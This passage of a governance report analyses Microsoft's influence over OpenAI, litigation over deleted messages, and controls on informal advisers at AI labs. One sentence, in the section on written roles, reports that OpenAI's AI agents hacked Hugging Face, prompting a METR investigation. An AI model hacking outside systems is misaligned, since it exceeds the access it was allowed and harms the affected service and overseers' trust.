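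OpenAI published only the summary. Farrow contrasts this with WilmerHale's investigations of the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, which led to published reports hundreds of pages long. The reported findings are about why the directors dismissed Altman, and without a full report, outsiders cannot tell how closely the lawyers examined Microsoft's part in his return.

### How the CMA judged the influence

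The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December 2023 because of Microsoft's "potentially important role" in bringing Altman back. It was too late to review the 2019 investment, which both the CMA and Microsoft say gave Microsoft material influence over OpenAI. The only question left was whether that influence had since increased to de facto control.

OpenAI changed its account during the investigation. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither level of control. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs", which the published decision does not name, and it later gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. By then OpenAI wanted to restructure and to buy computing power elsewhere, so it had a reason to stress its dependence on Microsoft, while Microsoft had a reason to play it down.

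The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events of November 2023. The directors had dismissed Altman for reasons unconnected with Microsoft. Microsoft's executives had dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI, and very few of their contacts were with directors. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but it gave weight to the pressure from OpenAI's staff and executives. It found that Altman had consulted Microsoft about the new board, but that Microsoft's role was "not decisive". The CMA's next sentence, which may give the reason, is redacted.

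The CMA found stronger evidence of influence in the ordinary business of the partnership. For years, Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of computing power, so it could put significant pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration never went ahead. The CMA does not say in its published text whether Microsoft blocked it.

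OpenAI had also acted against Microsoft's interests. It found new investors, pursued deals with third parties and launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's own customers. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power, but kept exclusive rights to the service that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. The CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership.

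This decision leaves open whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI in 2023, although people sometimes cite it as proof that Microsoft did not. The CMA asked whether Microsoft "currently" had control and relied particularly on changes made during the investigation, some of them only six weeks before the decision. It did not say what it would have decided in December 2023, when OpenAI still had to buy all its computing power from Microsoft. It also made no finding on whether the partnership harmed competition.

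### The European Commission and the FTC

The European Commission reached a similar result under a stricter test. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI on a lasting basis, so EU merger rules did not apply. Those rules define control as "decisive influence", which requires more than the ability to affect a company's policy. A veto over the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers can give an investor that influence. But the Commission usually treats a veto over mergers, dissolution or changes in capital as ordinary protection for a minority investor, and the "Major Decisions" in OpenAI's 2019 memo were mostly of this kind.

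An investor may therefore escape merger review in the EU but face it in the UK on the same facts. Vestager said the Commission would still ask further questions, under the rules on anticompetitive agreements, about Microsoft's exclusive rights in the partnership.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC can demand documents for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and it did so here. The staff found that the cloud companies had received large financial interests and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to limit the labs' actions. The labs had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

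The report also described how cloud partners may learn about a lab's models, finances and customers while developing competing products. Staff warned that this could give the partners an advantage over other developers, and that the deals could make it expensive for a lab to change supplier. The report made no finding that any of the companies acted illegally.

American merger law doesn't require control. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers even the purchase of a minority shareholding if it may substantially lessen competition, with an exception for purely passive investment. Musk's postponed antitrust claims include one under section 7, so a US court may still have to consider the partnership.

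### The claim that Microsoft helped a breach

The court in Musk's case had to decide whether Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders betray their donors, not whether it controlled OpenAI. An investor can do either without the other. Musk had to prove Microsoft's "actual knowledge". A defendant's hunch "that something fishy was going on" is not enough, but a plaintiff can use circumstantial evidence to show that the defendant must have known.

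Microsoft asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss the claim before trial, arguing that there was no evidence of such knowledge. She refused in January 2026. She cited Scott's 2018 email, the October 2020 notes, the 2022 plan to remove the nonprofit from formal control, and evidence that Microsoft's executives knew about OpenAI's charitable mission and Musk's role as a major donor. She wrote that this was "considerable evidence" from which a jury could find actual knowledge "beyond vague suspicion". At that stage she had to read the evidence in Musk's favour, and she did not find that Microsoft knew of any breach.

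Microsoft could reasonably answer that no witness had testified that anyone told it about duties owed to Musk. OpenAI had also promised in each investment agreement that the deal would not breach an obligation to anyone else. The judge thought this contradicted Musk's account but did not negate his evidence. Such promises are standard in large deals and are weak evidence of what executives privately believed.

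Scott wrote his email more than a year before Microsoft invested, and wondering whether donors knew does not show he had learned that they didn't. A July 2019 email from Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, may be more damaging. She wrote that OpenAI's cap on profits was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". The judge did not mention Hood's email. It suggests that at least one senior executive saw how little the cap would limit investors' returns, though a generous cap is not necessarily a breach of trust.

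The judge dismissed Musk's two other claims against Microsoft. One depended on a contract claim he had already dropped. The other, for unjust enrichment, failed because he had not shown that Microsoft received any benefit directly from him. OpenAI called the lawsuit "baseless," according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

At trial Musk's lawyers asked Nadella about an interview in which he had said of OpenAI, "we are below them, above them and around them". Zilis testified that she had taken the remark to mean complete control. Nadella said he had been talking about technology and reassuring customers that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI collapsed. His explanation fits the timing, since he made the remark during the crisis, but it accounts less well for the words "above them".

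Musk's lawyers also produced a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment. Nadella confirmed the figures and said the return could just as easily have been zero. The memo shows how much Microsoft stood to lose if OpenAI collapsed later that year, which explains why Microsoft's executives worked through that weekend, but it is much weaker evidence that they knew of a breach.

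The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never reached the claim against Microsoft, and no judge or jury has decided what Microsoft knew. Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim orally on the day of the verdict and said a short written ruling would follow, according to Law360. Microsoft, which denied the allegation throughout, welcomed the result, DW reported.

### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

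Anthropic gave its two largest cloud partners fewer formal rights than Microsoft had at OpenAI, at least in the early years. By November 2024, Amazon had committed $8 billion for a minority interest that converts into non-voting stock. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 and could not go above 15%, according to press reports of lawsuit documents. It had no voting rights, board seat or board observer. Both companies have since deepened their ties with Anthropic, so these terms may have changed and are worth checking against Anthropic's 2026 securities filing.

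In 2024, the CMA considered whether to review Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic and decided against reviewing either. It found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. It did not need to decide how much influence Amazon had, because Anthropic's UK business was too small for Amazon's investment to qualify for review.

Buying computing from two rivals, Amazon and Google, probably protects Anthropic more than their lack of board seats does. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board either, and much of its power came from being the only company OpenAI could buy computing from. If Amazon pressed Anthropic too hard, Anthropic could move some of its work to Google, although changing chips and software would take time and money.

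These comparisons cover only the companies' contracts. Nobody could have learned from OpenAI's 2019 and 2023 agreements that Nadella would later text Altman about who should sit on the board. Those texts became public because Musk sued, and no lawsuit has yet exposed private messages between Anthropic's leaders and its investors on a comparable scale.

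## Keeping and obtaining the record of informal communications

The texts between Altman and Nadella still existed when Musk's lawyers asked for them. If the two men had used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and set their messages to delete themselves within days, outsiders would have had to rely on the men's memories.

Private texts weaken oversight even when nobody deletes them. A lab can search its own email system and preserve what it finds, but it can't do that with a director's personal phone unless the director hands it over. If the head of a lab discusses its business from his email account at another company, the lab doesn't control the server that stores the emails, and the other company's staff may be able to read them.

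Quinn Emanuel's *Disappearing Messages, Permanent Consequences* (2026) gives encryption and privacy as the ostensible reasons for using disappearing-message apps, and a lab worried about spies has good reason to encrypt. But Signal users can turn off automatic deletion and keep the encryption, so security alone doesn't explain setting messages to delete after a week.

American law doesn't generally require companies to keep their executives' texts. Stockbrokers are an exception, and regulators have fined Wall Street firms well over $1 billion for business messages sent on unrecorded apps. An AI lab usually has to preserve its executives' texts only once it can foresee a lawsuit or an investigation.

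### When the duty to preserve begins

The duty to preserve evidence begins when a party knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to future litigation. It often begins earlier for the person who sues, because she knows her own plans. Suppose a lab's chief executive decides on 1 March to sue a chip supplier, and the supplier first hears of the dispute in a letter on 1 April. The executive should turn off automatic deletion on her phone in March, while the supplier may have no duty until April.

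The duty to preserve evidence covers relevant material in the party's possession, custody or control, whatever app or device holds it. It requires only reasonable steps, and lawyers normally start by sending employees a written notice (a litigation hold). An informal adviser who is not a party to the case usually has no duty to keep anything until a subpoena arrives. The lab's duty extends to the adviser's phone only if the lab has some right to what is on it, so an adviser without a contract can often lawfully delete the record.

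Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence. It applies only if the party should have preserved the material, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it.

| What the court then finds | What it may do |
|---|---|
| The loss harmed the other side's case | Order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" |
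| The party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence | Presume that the material was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case or enter judgment against the party |

Even gross carelessness does not justify the penalties in the second row, but judges can infer intent from the circumstances. In WeRide v. Kun Huang (2020), a dispute between self-driving car companies, a California federal court penalised a company by ending its defence after its chief executive had introduced a disappearing-message app during the case. Under the Delaware Court of Chancery's version of the rule, judges can presume that lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, whether the loss was intentional or reckless. On 26 May 2026, Laster, the judge in the Kalisman case, penalised the loss of Signal messages in a lawsuit over World Wrestling Entertainment's merger,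 according to Tosch Hoggatt, Goudiss and Hoschander in *Court of Chancery Imposes Sanctions for Spoliation of Signal Messages*.

Government investigations create the same duty. In January 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC added explicit references to chat tools and disappearing messages to their standard document demands and preservation letters. A Justice Department official said that companies and their lawyers would no longer be able to "feign ignorance". The Department also warned that failing to produce such messages could lead to obstruction of justice charges. The FTC said its demands had always covered these messages, so a company cannot safely assume it was free to delete them before 2024.

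### Google's deleted chats

Epic Games sued Google in August 2020 over its control of the market for Android apps. Google told several hundred employees to preserve evidence, but its internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on. Google left that choice to employees, including those it had told to preserve evidence.

In March 2023, Judge James Donato of the federal court in northern California ruled that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to keep them out of the litigation. The exact contents of the lost messages are unknown, but in some surviving chats employees suggested turning the history off before discussing sensitive subjects, which made an innocent explanation harder to believe.

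Donato ordered Google to pay some of the other side's legal costs. At the trial later that year, he told the jurors they could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case. The jury found for Epic on every claim but gave no reasons, so the effect of the deleted chats on the verdict is unknown.

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta declined to penalise Google for the same practice in the government's case over its search engine, because a penalty would not have changed his conclusions about its liability. He warned, however, that a company that leaves preservation to its employees does so at its own peril. Judges applying Rule 37(e) are therefore likely to differ over the remedy even when they agree about the conduct.

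### Musk's Signal messages in the Twitter case

A court considered Musk's use of Signal in 2022, when Twitter sued to make him complete his purchase of the company. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al*, McCormick (2022) concluded that Musk's side had probably let Signal automatically delete relevant messages and that these were "irretrievably lost".

Musk had produced no texts for 24 to 30 May or 1 to 7 June, both important periods in the dispute. He swore that he recalled only one Signal exchange about Twitter before the second week of May, with the investor Marc Andreessen, and that he had used no disappearing messages about the deal after that. Twitter had learned of the Andreessen exchange from a third party. Hours before a hearing, Musk's side produced a screenshot of another Signal exchange, between Musk and Jared Birchall, about routine scheduling of meetings with investors. The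 screenshot also showed the edge of a message from the day before. Given this evidence, McCormick thought it unlikely that these were the only two Signal exchanges.

An investigator can use phone logs to see when people were in touch, even if the messages are gone. The other person may also have kept copies of them. A week without messages during a crisis is a reason to ask whether people were using other apps.

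Musk denied intentionally deleting anything. McCormick could not tell whether the deletions happened after the duty to preserve began, so she did not find that he had broken the law. Musk's side dated the duty from 13 May, but she noted that a stockholder had named him in a lawsuit over the deal on 6 May. She postponed any penalty until after the trial, which never took place because Musk bought Twitter that October.

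### The dispute over disappearing messages at xAI

In August 2025 xAI and X sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas, alleging that the agreement to build ChatGPT into the iPhone unlawfully shut out rivals such as xAI's chatbot, Grok. In a brief of 2 February, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of systematically destroying evidence.

The accusation rests mainly on a sworn declaration by xAI's former finance chief, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said xAI's senior leaders discussed business "almost exclusively" on Signal, and that Musk set their messages to each other to delete within a week. He said more sensitive information disappeared sooner. He didn't recall anyone at xAI telling him to preserve documents. He also said that John Hering, an outside investor in xAI and a close friend of Musk, had told him to use Signal as soon as he was hired.

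The former finance chief now works for OpenAI, which gives him a reason to help its case. He can testify about what he saw and was told, but his belief that Musk set messages to disappear quickly to prevent their preservation is an opinion about Musk's motives. When asked to admit that their staff had used such apps for relevant messages, X and xAI denied it, saying they were not currently aware of any. OpenAI called this evasive, since nobody would now be aware of messages that had disappeared.

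Much depends on when the duty began. Musk attacked the Apple agreement on the day it was announced in June 2024, but did not publicly promise legal action until August 2025, after the finance chief had left. A complaint on social media is weak evidence that he was already planning a lawsuit. OpenAI's better argument is that xAI joined Musk's California lawsuit against it in November 2024, and that the case included antitrust claims. Messages comparing Grok with ChatGPT could have been relevant to that case, even if xAI was not yet planning to sue in Texas.

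The brief also goes too far in calling Musk a "recidivist spoliator" (someone who repeatedly destroys evidence), because McCormick left open whether he had any duty to keep the lost messages. OpenAI has firmer support in a September 2025 ruling from its California case with Musk, where the court wrote that something had "likely gone significantly wrong" with the production of Musk's texts.

OpenAI asked the Texas court to bar X and xAI from using disappearing messages for business and to appoint a neutral expert to investigate. At a hearing in May, X and xAI said they were still producing texts and messages from XChat, X's own messaging service, so some may have survived. The claim that xAI destroyed evidence remains unproven. Apple has since left the case (Katz, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, 2026). A jury in Fort Worth is due to hear the claims against OpenAI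 in March 2027 (凤凰网, *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋*, 2026).

### Emails kept at another company

OpenAI also wanted relevant emails from Musk's accounts at Tesla and SpaceX. Neither company was a party to the Texas case, and X and xAI said the accounts were outside their control. By OpenAI's count, X and xAI had produced ten emails that Musk wrote and two of his text exchanges by late May (MLex, *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages*, 2026).

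Magistrate Judge Hal Ray granted the request on 13 May. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) relies on the rule that a company controls any account its executive uses for company business. Ray also cited a July 2025 ruling in Musk v. Altman that Musk controls his work email at his various companies. That ruling fits the Texas case less well because Musk was a plaintiff in California, so his control was enough, whereas the plaintiffs in Texas were two of his companies.

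X and xAI based their objection on this difference. "Mr. Musk is not a plaintiff in this action," X wrote, according to MLex's *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026). X argued that OpenAI should get the emails from Tesla and SpaceX, which OpenAI had already subpoenaed. The argument has some force, because courts treat Musk's companies as separate from him and from each other, and Tesla's stockholders may not want xAI's lawyers searching Tesla's mail.

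Judge Mark Pittman rejected the objection in June, relying on evidence that xAI's finance chief had sent the company's financial updates to Musk's SpaceX address. 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails* quotes him as writing, "That alone is sufficient". He reasoned that a company has the right to obtain documents from a chief executive who does its business on an outside account. The ruling covers only the emails in the two accounts that are relevant to the lawsuit.

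Anyone seeking similar emails should therefore look first for one message that shows the mixing. The same emails may also help check a witness's account. 9to5Mac doesn't name the finance chief who sent the updates, but if he was the one who later joined OpenAI, his claim that he discussed business with Musk only on Signal and XChat was wrong.

A party must also persuade the judge that a particular person's files are worth searching. Ray ordered Apple to search the files of its software chief, Craig Federighi, who had probably been a key decision-maker on the ChatGPT agreement. He did not order a search of chief executive Tim Cook's files, because nobody had shown that Cook would have anything different. An aide's files can meet this test more easily than the executive's. Sam Teller, for instance, may have received news about OpenAI and passed it to Musk only by word of mouth.

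In the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against it, OpenAI argued that it did not control its employees' private messages on X, because California law bars employers from asking for access to workers' social media accounts. A magistrate judge nevertheless ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to produce some of the messages, SDNY Blog reports.

Using another company's email can also expose legal advice, because a court may decide that the messages were never confidential if that company's staff are allowed to read them. In the Twitter case, McCormick let Musk withhold emails with his lawyers on Tesla and SpaceX accounts in September 2022, after seeing evidence that nobody there would read his mail without his consent. An ordinary executive whose employer reserves the right to monitor email would probably have lost.

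### What stockholders can get in Delaware

Stockholders can seek some records before they sue. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating misconduct. They need some evidence to suggest a "credible basis" for suspicion, but they don't have to prove wrongdoing.

In KT4 Partners v. Palantir (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court held that this right can extend to emails. KT4, an early investor in the data-analysis company Palantir, had asked for information it was owed under an investors' agreement, and Palantir then amended the agreement to remove much of KT4's right to that information. The trial judge allowed KT4 to inspect formal records but not emails. The Supreme Court ruled that KT4 could also inspect emails about the amendments. Palantir had a history of neglecting corporate formalities, and the court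 reasoned that a company that conducts business through informal electronic messages can't then refuse to show them to stockholders. A company with proper minutes and resolutions could usually satisfy an inspection with those alone.

Delaware's legislature narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025, in the same bill that changed the rules on directors' independence. For demands made after 17 February 2025, "books and records" are limited to a fixed list, which includes the company's charter, minutes, papers given to the board, financial statements and questionnaires about directors' independence. Emails and texts are not on the list. If a company lacks minutes or certain other items, a court may order it to produce their "functional equivalent", which could be a group chat in which the directors made the decision. To get anything else, the stockholder must show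 a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular record is essential.

This preserves part of the Palantir ruling, but it doesn't help much when a back channel runs alongside formal minutes. Suppose a lab's chief executive agrees the terms of a cloud contract by text, and the board then meets and records its approval in minutes. Because minutes exist, a stockholder cannot ask for a substitute, even though the minutes leave out the negotiation that mattered. To get the texts, she would need strong evidence about them. Ordinary discovery will give her much wider access if she can sue and defeat a motion to dismiss, but she may need the texts to defeat that motion.

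The independence questionnaires are more promising for someone investigating a hidden tie, because a director who left a relationship out of the form has created a dated record of the omission. Investors in OpenAI Group could request such documents, unless they have signed away the right, as some start-ups require. Donors to the OpenAI Foundation could not use section 220, because they are not stockholders.

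### What Brockman's notes can prove

Greg Brockman's notes from 2017 are the most revealing informal record in Musk v. Altman. He wrote them for himself, and Musk calls them a diary. Musk obtained them because Brockman was a defendant. They show motives that Brockman did not mention in any of the assurances he sent to Musk.

In September 2017 Brockman called the talks "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November, after meeting Musk, he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a social purpose. He wrote that converting the nonprofit to a b-corp without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", and he expected Musk to say "correctly" that they hadn't been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit. Days later he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

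No board paper would have contained Brockman's own account of what he wanted. On whether he deceived Musk, that account is far better evidence than testimony given nine years later. Judge Gonzalez Rogers quoted it at length in her January 2026 order, according to FindLaw.

Yet private notes mix decisions with passing thoughts, and readers can't always tell them apart. "Cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit," Brockman wrote on 6 November, because if they created a b-corp three months later "then it was a lie". Musk's side can read this as a confession that the earlier assurances were false, but Brockman could also have been telling himself not to make a promise he might break. He wrote the note more than six weeks after his September assurance, so it is weaker evidence of what he believed in September.

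His later messages are a useful check. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit". This is weaker than a commitment, which suggests he chose his words with the November problem in mind. The wording also hid from Musk how much he and Sutskever wanted a for-profit.

The notes are weaker evidence about other people. When Brockman wrote "we", he was summarising what he thought Sutskever wanted, and Sutskever didn't write or approve the sentence. Under the rules of evidence, Musk could use Brockman's written statements against him, but OpenAI could not freely offer the favourable ones as proof that they were true. OpenAI could, however, ask the court to admit surrounding passages so that an extract didn't mislead the jury. The jury decided the case on timing, so it never said which reading of the notes it believed.

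## Setting up controls on informal advisers, and checking that they work

Brockman's notes became public because Musk sued, years after Brockman wrote them. A lab that wants to know about its back channels sooner must track them itself. No statute sets out how to control informal advisers, but labs already apply most of the necessary controls to directors and investors.

A workable procedure has seven steps. An invented case shows what each can detect. Ruth, a retired chip engineer, advises a lab's head of computing on cooling. She is unpaid and has signed nothing. Her friend Daniel, a former colleague, runs sales at the company that supplies the lab's chips.

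| Date in 2027 | What happens | Who learns what | Control that should have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Ruth starts advising by telephone | Only the head of computing knows about her role | The list of outsiders and a written role |
| 8 March | He emails her the lab's chip forecast | Ruth learns that the lab needs 40,000 chips by September or its next model will be late | Limits on access |
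| 20 March | Ruth has dinner with Daniel | Daniel learns that the lab can't wait | A record of their friendship, which would have kept chip supply away from her |
| 14 April | The supplier raises its price by 12% | The lab learns the price but not the reason | The contact log, which would show who had the forecast |
| 10 May | Daniel tells Ruth in confidence that the supplier may invest in a rival lab | Ruth knows, and the lab doesn't | Her duty to report a new conflict and step back |
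| 2 June | The supplier announces the investment | Everyone | A rule that ends or reviews access the same day |
| 9 June | Ruth joins a call about other suppliers | Ruth, and by the weekend Daniel, learn that the lab has no alternative before December | Recusal and ended access |

### List the outsiders

The list of informal advisers should include anyone outside the lab who regularly receives or gives non-public information, such as an investor, a safety evaluator, a former employee or an executive's friend. "Regularly" needs a simple definition, such as three conversations in a quarter. The company secretary, or someone else outside the chief executive's office, can ask senior employees for names and check them against calendars, guest accounts and access lists for shared documents.

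This takes a few days at first and a few hours each quarter. Executives will most often evade it by thinking of an adviser as a friend and leaving them off the list. The sign is a name that keeps appearing in an executive's calendar but isn't on the list. OpenAI's leaders could easily have listed Zilis in 2018, but they might have missed Sam Teller, who received some of the same news. The head of computing might also leave out Ruth, but his calendar shows a call with her every Monday.

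### Put each role in writing

A one-page document is enough. It should state what the adviser helps with, which employee she answers to, what she may see, whom she may tell, whether she also speaks for anyone else, and when the arrangement ends. It should also include a promise of confidentiality, which may be the clearest legal duty an unpaid adviser has.

Some experts will refuse to sign a page listing the subjects they advise on. The page can also create a legal risk for the lab. If it authorises the adviser to receive messages on the lab's behalf, a warning given to her may count as notice to the lab. People can evade the page's limits with vague wording, since "strategic advice" covers almost anything. If the adviser's messages keep straying beyond the listed subjects, the lab needs to either add the new subjects to the page or stop the messages about them.

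Employees who deal with outsiders need the same clarity. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. METR, which evaluates AI models, was investigating an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face. Korbak says he was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

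OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), a commentary by Koch and two other advocates for whistleblowers, reports that the researchers deny dealing with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". When Nolan wrote, OpenAI had not named the organisation, and nobody outside knew exactly what the researchers had shared. A written mandate saying which evaluators each researcher could talk to, and about what, would make it easier to judge who is right.

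### Record ties and interests

The adviser should fill in a short form listing any family, close friends, employers and investments connected with the lab's suppliers, investors, customers and rivals. The form should cover indirect holdings and include a box to tick if she has a tie she isn't free to describe. Zilis could have ticked such a box in 2021. The adviser should update the form within a week of any change. Ruth might not think of Daniel as a conflict, but she would probably name him if the form had a question about friends at the lab's suppliers.

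Very few employees should be able to read the form, because it is intrusive and some people have security reasons for keeping a relationship private. An adviser can evade it with answers that are literally true but incomplete. Two warning signs are a form that isn't updated when the adviser changes jobs and a news report that reveals more than the form did.

Someone must also decide whether a declared tie matters. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince run companies that are important enough as customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical assessment, adds that Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. These ties are public and may be harmless. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to say which directors it considers independent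 and what standard it uses, so that outsiders can check the board's judgement.

### Limit access

An information barrier is a set of rules and access limits that stop information passing between people or companies. For an adviser, it can be a single folder that holds only what her role requires, which the lab can close at any time. Ruth needed the cooling designs but not the delivery dates. This control is the most likely to have protected the lab, because without the forecast she would have had nothing useful to tell Daniel.

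The barrier may leave the lab with worse advice. Without the schedule, Ruth could recommend a cooling system that takes too long to install. An employee can get round the barrier by reading a document aloud to an adviser over the phone. A sign of this is that the adviser asks about something nobody sent her. Barriers also fail by accident. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had left available to her, and that she reported it within minutes.

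### Require recusal

An adviser has no vote, so recusal means that nobody at the lab consults her on the subject or sends her papers about it. Ruth should have recused herself from advising on chip supply from the start because of her friendship with Daniel. When he told her about the planned investment, she couldn't repeat it, but she could have told the lab that she had a new conflict and had to stop advising on anything related to chips.

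Recusal can remove the person who knows most about a subject. Altman says OpenAI's board asked him to join the Reddit talks for this reason. Recusal also does little good if it starts late, as Altman's did over Helion. By his account, it covered only the decision to proceed and the final terms. Two warning signs are minutes that record a withdrawal only at the vote and a recused person's name on the list of people who received the papers.

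### Log important contacts

Logging every conversation would be too much work, so the lab should log only contacts about safety, board matters and funding, including large purchases such as chips. The employee, not the adviser, should write a one-line entry within two working days, giving the date, the people involved, the subject, and any documents exchanged or promises made.

Each log entry takes about a minute. The larger drawback is that an opponent in a lawsuit may obtain the log, and the lab may have to preserve it once a dispute is likely. The easiest way to evade the log is to treat a business call as personal. An empty log in the week of a funding round suggests that people have stopped filling it in.

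### End access when interests diverge

In a declaration of early February 2025, Sam Altman described a rule of this kind for OpenAI's investors. Certain investors with continuing access to confidential information would lose that access if they made "non-passive investments" in a competitor (Foretek 2025, *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'*). Altman said this was necessary to prevent misuse of the information and that he understood it to be "industry standard".

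Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said little about the rule. OpenAI had argued that an investor closely involved with two competitors could misuse what it learned from one of them. She wrote that the court "takes no position on the ultimate issue of fact" and that who would win was debatable, but noted that Musk and xAI had not rebutted this possible business justification. She refused their request for lack of evidence, so her decision doesn't establish that such a rule is lawful or that OpenAI applied it as Altman described.

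OpenAI soon had reason to use it. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported that two OpenAI investors, Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital, were likely to invest in Anthropic too. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that Sequoia could lose access to OpenAI's information, though it wrongly described Altman's declaration as trial testimony. It is unclear whether Sequoia had continuing access or whether OpenAI ended it.

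An investor can try to evade the rule by calling its stake in a rival passive while one of its partners advises the rival every week. The lab should define "non-passive" in the contract to include advice as well as board seats. If the investor still logs in or receives monthly accounts after investing in the rival, nobody has enforced the rule. The lab may lose an investor's goodwill by enforcing it, and the investor will still know what it has already read.

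People often leave by their own choice, but a lab shouldn't depend on them doing so. Reid Hoffman left OpenAI's board in 2023 to avoid conflicts with his own AI company, Inflection, according to Fortune (2025). Ruth's written role could have said that her access would end if a company where she had a close tie invested in a rival. The lab would then have closed her folder on 2 June, a week before the call about other suppliers.

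### What the attorneys general require

The agreements that let OpenAI restructure in October 2025 contain several similar controls for its boards. Besides the rules on safety decisions and independent directors, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these conditions:

- OpenAI must have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, and only independent directors may sit on the Group's audit, pay and nominating committees.
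- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee must have an effective right, by contract, to approve the Group's actions on safety and security.
- Directors who serve on both boards must attend yearly training on their duties to each.
- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of the Group's mission, a cut in its power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
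- The Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

The Delaware Department of Justice obtained many of the same commitments on safety and board control, and a promise of advance notice of significant corporate governance changes.

None of these conditions mentions outside advisers. The closest is the requirement for conflict-of-interest policies, which doesn't say whom the policies must cover. The House Oversight Committee asked OpenAI for its conflict-of-interest policies on directors and officers. OpenAI could extend these policies to informal advisers, and California's officials could use a quarterly meeting to ask who those advisers are.

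Some evidence suggests that the safety committee uses its powers. Kolter, its chair, testified in Musk's case that it had twice formally requested delays to models and met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which reports his testimony, found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the Group. The committee's members are all part-time directors and are unlikely to read contact logs unless OpenAI gives them staff to do it.

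### How employees can report a back channel

An employee may notice a back channel before any reviewer does. SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, gives whistleblower protections to some employees of "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, so the law may not cover every well-known lab.

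The law gives the strongest protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

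Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The person who reports gets monthly updates, and officers and directors see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. Because officers and directors might not see a report for three months, an employee may do better to go to the attorney general if an outside adviser is persuading the chief executive to skip tests on a model due for release next week.

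The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is little money for a large lab, but an employee can also sue. Under the text at FindLaw, if the employee shows that a report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

Many back channels would fall outside this law. An engineer who realises that Ruth has told the supplier about the September deadline has found a commercial leak, not a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, would protect the engineer only if they had reasonable cause to believe that someone had broken the law. The lab's own policy should therefore protect such reports and send them to someone other than the executive involved.

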